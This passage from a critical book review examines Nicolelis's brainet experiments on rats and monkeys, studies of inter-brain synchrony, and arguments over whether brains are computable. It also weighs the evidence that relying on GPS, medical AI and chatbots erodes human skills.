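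### Four rats and three monkeys

The laboratory later built what it called an organic computer. Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) reported in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* that groups of three or four rats matched or beat single rats at several tasks, including storing a memory and forecasting the weather.

In the first task, a computer sent the same burst of pulses into the touch cortex of four rats at once, then checked whether their brain activity rose and fell together. If the activity of at least three rats correlated with that of the rest at 0.2 or more, all four got water. The rats met this threshold in 58 per cent of trials, against 46 per cent without the pulses. The rate fell to 31 per cent when no water was offered and to 39 per cent under anaesthesia, so the pulses alone can't explain the result.

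But the paper acknowledges that the rats exchanged no neural information in this task. They received the pulses and the reward, and could partly see a neighbour through Plexiglas. After the pulses they typically began to whisk and lick, and the team's measure of activity is a good indicator of both, so four thirsty rats that lick on the same cue will look synchronised even if they don't influence one another.

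In another task, the group told two patterns of pulses apart 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for single rats. The computer pooled the neurons' "votes" and gave the best neurons more weight. Even an unweighted vote improves accuracy. If four independent judges are each right 61 per cent of the time, a majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, is right about two-thirds of the time. The group could therefore have outscored single rats without the rats cooperating. Under anaesthesia the group still scored 61 per cent, the same as a single rat awake, though that figure comes from only two sessions.

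The memory task did pass a message from brain to brain. The computer gave the first rat one of two patterns, worked out from its neurons' activity which one it had received, and sent the matching pattern to the second rat on the next trial. The message then went to a third rat and back to the first. It was decoded correctly at all four steps 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent, or (1/2)⁴, by chance. This is about 77 per cent accuracy per step, a clear improvement on the 2013 result. However, the computer stored the message between trials and then sent it to the next rat.

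The weather forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because the rats only recognised patterns of pulses and the forecast came from a rule written by people. The data came from one August day at Raleigh-Durham airport. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure. The computer then applied the rule, that rising temperature and falling pressure make rain more likely, and sent the answer to all three rats as a new pattern to identify. The rats completed both stages correctly 41 per cent of the time.

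In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) combined signals from the brains of two or three monkeys but sent none directly into them. The monkeys sat in separate rooms, unable to see or hear each other, and watched a virtual arm on a screen. A computer estimated from each monkey's neural activity where the animal meant to move the arm, then averaged the estimates.

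In the three-monkey version, the arm moved in three dimensions, but each monkey saw and controlled only two, so two monkeys shared each axis. Their success rate rose from 20 to 78 per cent over 11 sessions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to joint behaviour, because all three monkeys had already had long practice at moving an arm alone and the computer didn't get better at reading their individual signals. In a two-monkey version, the gap between the partners' reactions shrank from 200 milliseconds to 10.

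The improvement is real, but it's less clear that it came from teamwork. As far as a monkey could tell, it was controlling an arm that didn't fully respond to it. Each animal could have learned separately to watch the screen closely and respond promptly, and they would then have moved together. The paper itself gives this kind of explanation for one finding, attributing the correlation in the monkeys' brain activity before a target appeared to both animals attending to the same arm. Andrea Stocco of the University of Washington called the combined animals a "superorganism" in The Scientist's *Three Monkey Brains, One Robotic Arm*, and the Nicolelis Lab wrote that they could "literally merge" their brain activity, but the merging consisted of a computer combining numbers.

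### Synchrony without wires

No wires connect the members of a society, so *Interbrain cortical synchronization encodes multiple aspects of social interactions in monkey pairs* (Tseng, Rajangam and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant to the book's larger claims. The researchers recorded brain activity wirelessly from two monkeys at a time in one room. One, the passenger, rode in a computer-driven wheelchair to a grape dispenser. The other, the observer, watched from a corner and got juice when the passenger reached the grape. The monkeys' motor cortex activity synchronised in episodes, which took up about 20 per cent of the time in one pair and 36 per cent in the other.

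Two brains can synchronise without having any effect on each other. If two people watch the same film, it will drive parts of both their brains in similar ways. Suppose that the film causes variation σₛ² in the activity of some region in each viewer, and that unrelated processes add variation σₙ². The correlation between the two viewers is then

r = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²)

If the film accounts for half the variation, r is 0.5, even if the viewers live in different countries and watch it years apart.

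Tseng's monkeys shared many inputs, including the moving wheelchair, the noise of its motor and simultaneous rewards. Tseng and colleagues compared their recordings with scrambled data and found more synchrony than chance would produce, but the comparison did not show what caused it. They acknowledge that motor noise, facial expressions and eye contact may have contributed.

Synchrony also varied with the monkeys' roles. In one pair, it was more frequent at close range when the dominant monkey was the passenger, and less frequent when she was the observer. The chair's motor makes the same noise whoever is riding, so the monkeys were responding to more than raw sights and sounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that social rank was involved. But the other pair showed nearly the opposite pattern when the same dominant monkey was the passenger. The study had only three monkeys, with the dominant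 one in both pairs, so it cannot separate the effect of rank from that of temperament.

The standard check for shared input is to shuffle the trials, matching one animal's activity in one trial with its partner's in another. This removes any correlation specific to a single trial but keeps what comes from events that repeat in the same way every time. *Meso-Py*, which describes a system for imaging the cortex of two mice at once, reports a correlation of 0.19 between their activity while they interacted and roughly zero before and after. Shuffling reduced it to 0.02. The correlation didn't rise in mice with a fluorescent marker that doesn't respond to neural activity, which makes an imaging artefact unlikely.

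Ramakrishnan's team ran a similar check on the monkeys' movements and found extra coordination in every session in which the monkeys moved the arm with their brains, but in only 3 of 13 joystick sessions. But shuffling can't rule out the effect of a shared event that differs from trial to trial, and both monkeys were watching the arm, which took a slightly different path each time.

Human studies have the same difficulty. In *Inter-Brain Synchronization during Social Interaction*, Dumas, Nadel and colleagues (2010) recorded electrical brain activity at the scalp (EEG) from nine pairs of people who took turns imitating each other's hand movements. Their brain activity synchronised when their movements did, but two people who make the same movement at the same time will have similar brain activity anyway. *Positive interactions and active mentalizing facilitate inter-brain synchronization in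 couples* reports that 42 couples showed more synchrony between 14 and 31 hertz in pleasant interactions than in unpleasant ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because smiling and laughing produce muscle signals in the same range. Synchrony was also higher when partners thought about mental states than when they counted, which is a more useful finding because two people can also count together.

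Tseng and colleagues describe an experiment that scanned one person's brain as they told a story, and later scanned other people's brains as they listened to it. The listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's much more closely if they shared a language, so the match depended on understanding as well as sound. But the speaker had finished before the listeners began, so their brains could hardly have been acting as one system.

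The best way to find out whether synchrony has an effect is to impose it. In 2021, Yiyuan Yang and colleagues at Northwestern University used pulses of light to activate neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice, and found that mice receiving synchronised pulses interacted more than mice whose pulses were out of step. This is good evidence that synchrony can affect how sociable mice are, but it doesn't show that synchrony can produce a shared religion or a currency.

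### From the bison hunt to deadly ideas

In chapter 2, Nicolelis imagines a bison hunt. A whistle makes the bison look up, then fire and shouts come from the bushes at the same time, and the first blows land within seconds. He calls the hunters a parallel organic computer and a human brainet. The word "brainet" suits them fairly well, because they have to act at the same moment and each responds to what the others do.

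Nicolelis uses Dunbar's work to explain how such groups hold together. Other primates do it by grooming, which takes up 10 to 20 per cent of their time. Dunbar estimates that a human group of 150 would have to spend 30 to 40 per cent of the day on it, and he thinks that talk, most of it gossip, replaced grooming. Nicolelis adds that companies with more than about 150 employees start to need managers and procedures. This doesn't support the case for brainets of millions, because his own example suggests that groups grow past the limit through administration. The figure of 150 is also uncertain. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues at Stockholm University recalculated it in 2021 with newer methods, they got ranges as wide as 4 to 520 people.

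Stone toolmaking is his best historical case for testing what the word "brainet" adds. In his account, someone throws a flint at a rock wall, notices that the flakes cut, and starts breaking stones on purpose while others watch. Watching an action activates some of the same brain areas as performing it, which researchers call motor resonance. If the watchers then copy the action, this is called motor contagion. Rhesus monkeys mostly copy the goal of an action, while humans are much better at copying the whole procedure, and language makes teaching faster still. The skill spreads almost like a virus and creates a toolmaking brainet, which improves the method and passes it on to later generations.

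Every step in this story is imitation or communication. Motor resonance may well help explain how people imitate, although Tseng's experiment offers only mixed support for this. About 44 per cent of the neurons recorded in the passengers' primary motor cortex tracked the wheelchair's velocity, compared with only 0.5 per cent of the observers', though rather more of the observers' neurons tracked its position.

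The word "brainet" is supposed to add that the brains are synchronised closely enough to act as one, which doesn't fit the toolmakers. Hand axes kept much the same form for over a million years. Almost none of their makers ever met, and most were not alive at the same time. They shared a tradition, but they can't have been a single system in the way that the hunters or the wired rats might be.

Henrich's "collective brain" explains this case better, because it requires only that people copy one another and occasionally improve on what they copy. It also predicts that large, well-connected populations will keep more complex tools than small, isolated ones. Henrich has used it to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, although archaeologists dispute this example. Nicolelis adopts the collective brain as the main function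 of brainets, but it is hard to see what further prediction follows from synchrony.

Chapter 11 extends the idea from skills to beliefs. According to its title, mental abstractions, information viruses and hyperconnectivity create deadly brainets, schools of thought and the outlook of an age. An information virus is an idea that spreads from brain to brain and binds the people who catch it into a group. Richard Dawkins suggested something similar in 1976, when he coined "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by copying, and he later described religions as viruses of the mind. The comparison with a virus is useful for thinking about how fast ideas spread, since more contact between people should speed them up. It is less useful for explaining why a school of thought lasts, which depends a lot on who trains the students and who gets the jobs.

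The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a fair test of this idea, because a radio station urged Hutus to kill their Tutsi neighbours. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10 per cent of the violence. They also increased militia killings in neighbouring villages, much as a contagion would. But the broadcasts don't account for the other 90 per cent or so, much of which was the work of soldiers, militias and local officials who organised the killing and threatened people who refused to join in.

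## Could living with digital systems make human brains work more like machines?

The last two chapters of *The True Creator of Everything* warn that people who spend their lives among digital machines may come to think like them. This warning makes more sense if brains are not already digital machines, and chapter 6 argues that they are not. Nicolelis and Cicurel had made this argument in their 2015 monograph. Nicolelis (2018) made it again in *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated*, which used the phrase that became the book's title.

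### The case against the brain as a Turing machine

A Turing machine follows a finite list of exact rules, one step at a time. Turing proved in 1936 that there are problems no such machine can solve. For instance, no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop.

Nicolelis thinks the brain is also beyond such machines, and gave several reasons in a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles of The WorldPost. Evolution made the brain through a long series of accidents, without a blueprint, and he holds that nobody can reverse-engineer something they didn't build. The brain also keeps changing itself, so its behaviour stops fitting any equation, as the stock market's does. The monograph also argues, in Pacífico and Dantas's summary, that no program can compute how the brain's electromagnetic fields arise or what they do.

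He also told Miles that people misuse the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. In his view, it was never meant to cover nature. He is right about that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates the thesis about procedures, which has compelling support, from much bolder claims about all physical processes. But if the thesis doesn't apply to brains, it also can't show that brains do things a Turing machine can't compute.

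The argument from evolution is weak. The heart also evolved, yet William Harvey worked out how it pumps blood without having built one, and surgeons now implant artificial hearts. The stock market comparison confuses predicting a system with simulating it. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, yet computer models of the atmosphere produce realistic storms.

That leaves the fields, and here the main reply is that a computer can simulate a continuous system as closely as anyone needs. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, give a simple case, a quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size:

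dx/dt = −x, with x = 1 at the start

An analogue circuit solves this with a smoothly falling voltage. A digital computer takes small steps of length h and multiplies x by (1 − h) at each one. After one unit of time, the true value is 0.3679. The computer gets 0.3660 with a hundred steps and 0.3677 with a thousand, and it can get closer with more steps.

Bournez's part of the article gives the general result that, on a bounded range, the standard mathematical model of an analogue computer can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. An imaginary device that could read a quantity to infinitely many decimal places could compute more functions, but not if its answers had to stay correct despite arbitrarily small disturbances. Brains are too noisy to rely on such precision.

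Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, criticises Nicolelis but agrees with him that minds are not computable. In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*, Setzer (2023) nonetheless gives evidence for the reply, noting that analogue computers died out because digital ones began simulating them with far greater precision.

The reply has limits, because how closely a computer can approximate a process depends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, on the process, on what people know about it and on the computing power available. Small errors can also grow quickly. If an error doubled every tenth of a second, a mismatch of one part in a billion would become as large as the simulated value itself in three seconds. A simulation of someone's brain would then soon diverge from the original. A second biological copy would also diverge, because of the noise,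 but it would still be a working brain.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a related argument that avoids this reply. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting conditions, but argue that nobody can obtain these, because a full physical description would cover roughly 10²⁶ particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but a simulation may not need that much detail, since weather models work without representing individual air molecules. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, but this is also true of a person.

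Even if the fields do everything Nicolelis and Cicurel claim, two similar views suggest that they would rule out only a digital brain, and that someone might still build an analogue one. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, presents a digital-and-analogue theory much like theirs as a route to conscious machines. Research in Estonia (2026) describes "biological computationalism", a view from the University of Tartu that engineers should look for the right kind of computing matter instead of the right program.

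### What Nicolelis fears

Unlike many people who worry about AI, Nicolelis doesn't expect machines to overtake human beings. In a 2017 Wall Street Journal essay, which Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist offers warning on brain-machine interface* (2017) summarises, he wrote that digital technology will never surpass what brains can do, but that "it can shape them, and that is the biggest danger". Nicolelis (2017) had raised the same concern earlier that year in *Are we at risk of becoming biological digital machines?*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

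In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, Nicolelis said the danger comes from the brain's plasticity. People are surrounded by digital devices for hours a day and get many rewards from using them, so he fears that in the long run the brain may imitate the way the devices operate as best it can, at the expense of emotion, creativity and intuition. He told Miles that people would also become more alike, because they would all take guidance from the same technology. The essay also lists sympathy, improvisation and social skills as at risk.

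Nicolelis and Cicurel consider the belief that digital machines can emulate all human behaviour both mistaken and part of the danger. The synopsis reprinted in Touche Livros' *The Relativistic Brain* ranks it among the greatest threats to human culture and freedom. Their warning about digital life could hold even if the belief were true, since a driver can lose her sense of direction whether or not a computer could simulate her brain. People have also worked like Turing machines before. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by fixed rules, and Turing modelled his machine on one. Those clerks presumably didn't think this way outside work, so the question is whether the habit of following fixed rules spreads beyond the task.

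Nicolelis's examples vary widely in quality. The best is London taxi drivers, whose posterior hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, is larger than other people's. He infers that drivers who rely on satellite navigation will miss out on this growth. In a 2011 study, Eleanor Maguire and Katherine Woollett followed trainee drivers and found growth only in those who passed the exam testing their knowledge of the city's streets, which supports his inference. But a driver who misses out on this growth still has a normal hippocampus.

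He also cited a fall in the average attention span from twelve seconds to eight, one second less than a goldfish's. The numbers come from a 2015 Microsoft marketing report that took them from a statistics website, and journalists who looked for the underlying research couldn't find any. In the essay he blamed "automation addiction" for 51 air accidents in five years, citing the US aviation regulator. The Associated Press had reported the same number in 2011, but as an airline association's count of accidents in which pilots lost control of the aircraft, whatever the cause.

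These slips support a complaint by Zagalo, who thought the book's near-catastrophic predictions were its most paradoxical feature because Nicolelis treats the effects of media, computers and social networks so lightly. Zagalo takes those effects seriously. Three days before the review, he recommended *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social networks, and called for regulation. He thought the film was short on media theory, though, and said that artists also use whatever techniques best hold attention. He would accept some alarmism if it got politicians to act, but a book that claims to explain what technology does to the brain has to meet a higher standard.

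The warning contains at least three testable claims: that people lose skills they hand over to machines, that handing them over changes their brains, and that their thinking becomes more rule-bound.

### Skills that people hand over

In a much-cited 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first tests, and those who had used GPS most in between had declined most. The heavier users hadn't rated their own sense of direction as worse, which makes it less likely that they used GPS because they were already bad at navigating. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use GPS or do without it.

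A more worrying case comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had done over 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they already had these skills before the AI was introduced.

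The doctors may have stopped looking so hard, but the study is weak evidence for the size of any such effect because the researchers didn't randomise patients. The colonoscopies done with AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the old rate. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed too, perhaps the mix of patients or the workload. The findings are a good reason to run a randomised trial.

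Pilots have lived with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched the automatic systems off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. Nicolelis would expect thinking skills to suffer in this way, though the pilots who had let their minds wander least while the automation flew did better.

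Other experiments concern skills that people never acquire. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and wasn't reliably faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

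Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. An ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks in maths practice by 48 per cent, but once it was taken away they did 17 per cent worse in the exam than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127 per cent and did no detectable harm. Both groups used a digital system but only one was worse off, which counts against a theory that blames exposure to digital logic and suggests that the harm comes from handing over the thinking.

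### Changes in brain activity

The best-known brain recordings come from Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025). They had 54 people write short essays while wearing EEG caps. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes depend on one another, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the unaided group. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

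None of this is surprising in people who are doing less of the work, and it doesn't show that the tool altered their brains. In a fourth session, months later, ChatGPT users wrote without help and still showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers. This is the most important result for Nicolelis's argument, but only 18 people took part, divided between two conditions. The former ChatGPT users were also writing their first unaided essay, while the comparison group had already written several, so lack of practice could explain the difference. Milan Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results, and recommended more cautious conclusions.

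Evidence from older people suggests otherwise. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of about 411,000 adults, mostly over 50, and found that those who used digital technology had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment. People in cognitive decline tend to stop using computers, which probably explains part of the difference. But if everyday digital life harmed brains as much as Nicolelis suggests, it would be strange for users to show less impairment.

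### Thinking by rule

The claim that people will think more like computers is the most distinctive part of Nicolelis's warning and has the least evidence behind it. His prediction that people will become more alike has more support. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had nearly 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more. This result covers only what people write while they have help. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) also tested people afterwards, in experiments with 1,100 participants. They found that AI improved creative performance while it was available but could hinder it once people worked alone again.

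There is some sign of the imitation Nicolelis describes. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of academic talks and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of them may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT wrote. Even if they weren't, people pick up words from anyone they talk with often, and adopting a machine's vocabulary is very different from thinking in binary logic.

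The evidence on empathy is mixed. Sara Konrath found that American students' scores on a standard questionnaire fell between 1979 and 2009. But when she and her colleagues extended the data to 2018, they found that scores had been rising since about 2008, while smartphones were spreading.

The technology has also changed since Nicolelis made the argument. He told Miles that a computer given situation X will always answer Y. That is fairly true of a tax form, but chatbots often answer the same question differently, in fluent and sometimes evasive prose. If brains absorb the regularities of whatever they're exposed to, heavy chatbot users should end up sounding like chatbots, which might make them worse thinkers but wouldn't make them more rigid.

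### Nicolelis on AI since the book

In July 2023 Nicolelis told the newspaper Folha de São Paulo that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial. He said intelligence emerges from organisms dealing with their environment and each other, so algorithms are not intelligent "by definition". A chess program, he argued, wins because chess has fixed rules, but it couldn't survive a night at a Palmeiras football match. He still thought the risks of AI were tremendous, and compared it with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that was given a mission to complete but no instruction to spare the crew.

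Setzer's commentary goes through the interview answer by answer. He agrees with Nicolelis that people must supervise these systems. Two years before the Polish study, he feared that doctors who relied on them would lose the ability to diagnose. He rejects the remark that AI is not artificial since people made it, because by that standard a tractor is natural. Nicolelis had also said that Turing called on an "oracle", meaning a human being, for problems his machine couldn't solve. Setzer had studied Turing's life and didn't recognise this. Turing introduced an oracle in 1939 as a purely mathematical device, and said only that it "cannot be a machine".

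Setzer also agrees that minds are not computable, but this adds little support because he starts from premises Nicolelis would reject. He believes the brain doesn't produce thought, and he draws on the spiritual philosopher Rudolf Steiner.

By 2026 Nicolelis was talking more about the technology industry's power than about neuroscience. He said in June that technology companies want governments and individuals to depend on them permanently, and that humanity had for the first time created something that could stop it from working out its own future (Brasil 247, *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil*, 2026). In *A democracia representativa está morrendo no mundo todo*, Santos (2026) reports that Nicolelis accused the industry's "overlords" of exploiting young people's loss of faith in politicians and of wanting a global technocratic monarchy.

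In August, in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), Nicolelis asked whether saving time is worth it if your memory is wasting away six months later. He also said that AI makes no difference to the ordinary person's life. It is hard to hold both views, because memory loss would make a difference to an ordinary person's life. He called AI "a future without a future" because it draws only on what has already happened, but he denied being against technology and insisted that people still have alternatives.

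Nicolelis's predictions about what machines can do have held up poorly. In 2015 he told Miles that computer-written text would have no metaphors, irony or second meanings, and that a computer would never produce intuition. In 2023 even Setzer, who is not an enthusiast, called ChatGPT's prose a marvel. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

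Landgrebe and Smith distrust AI's test scores because the answers may have been in the models' training data. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Some of those flaws led the tests to reject correct solutions, which would have made the model look worse than it was. The worry about leaked answers is reasonable for old tests, but it does not apply to a first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since no earlier proof could have been in the training data.

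Nicolelis was wrong about what machines can achieve. He could reply that mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules. It does have fixed rules for checking a proof, but finding one takes what mathematicians have always called intuition, or something that does the same job.

The proof doesn't show whether brains are computable. A Turing machine that listed every possible proof, shortest first, would eventually reach a proof of any provable statement, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. Such machines can therefore prove theorems in principle, and an AI that does it quickly shows nothing about how brains work. Good performance also doesn't show whether a system has a mind. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) put the probability that current language models are conscious between below 0.01 and about 0.8, depending on the theory of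 consciousness and the reading of the evidence they assumed.

Human performance can't prove Nicolelis right either. A person would have to do something no Turing machine can, such as tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Nobody is known to have this ability, and no test could fully establish it, because a computer can store the correct answers to any finite set of questions.
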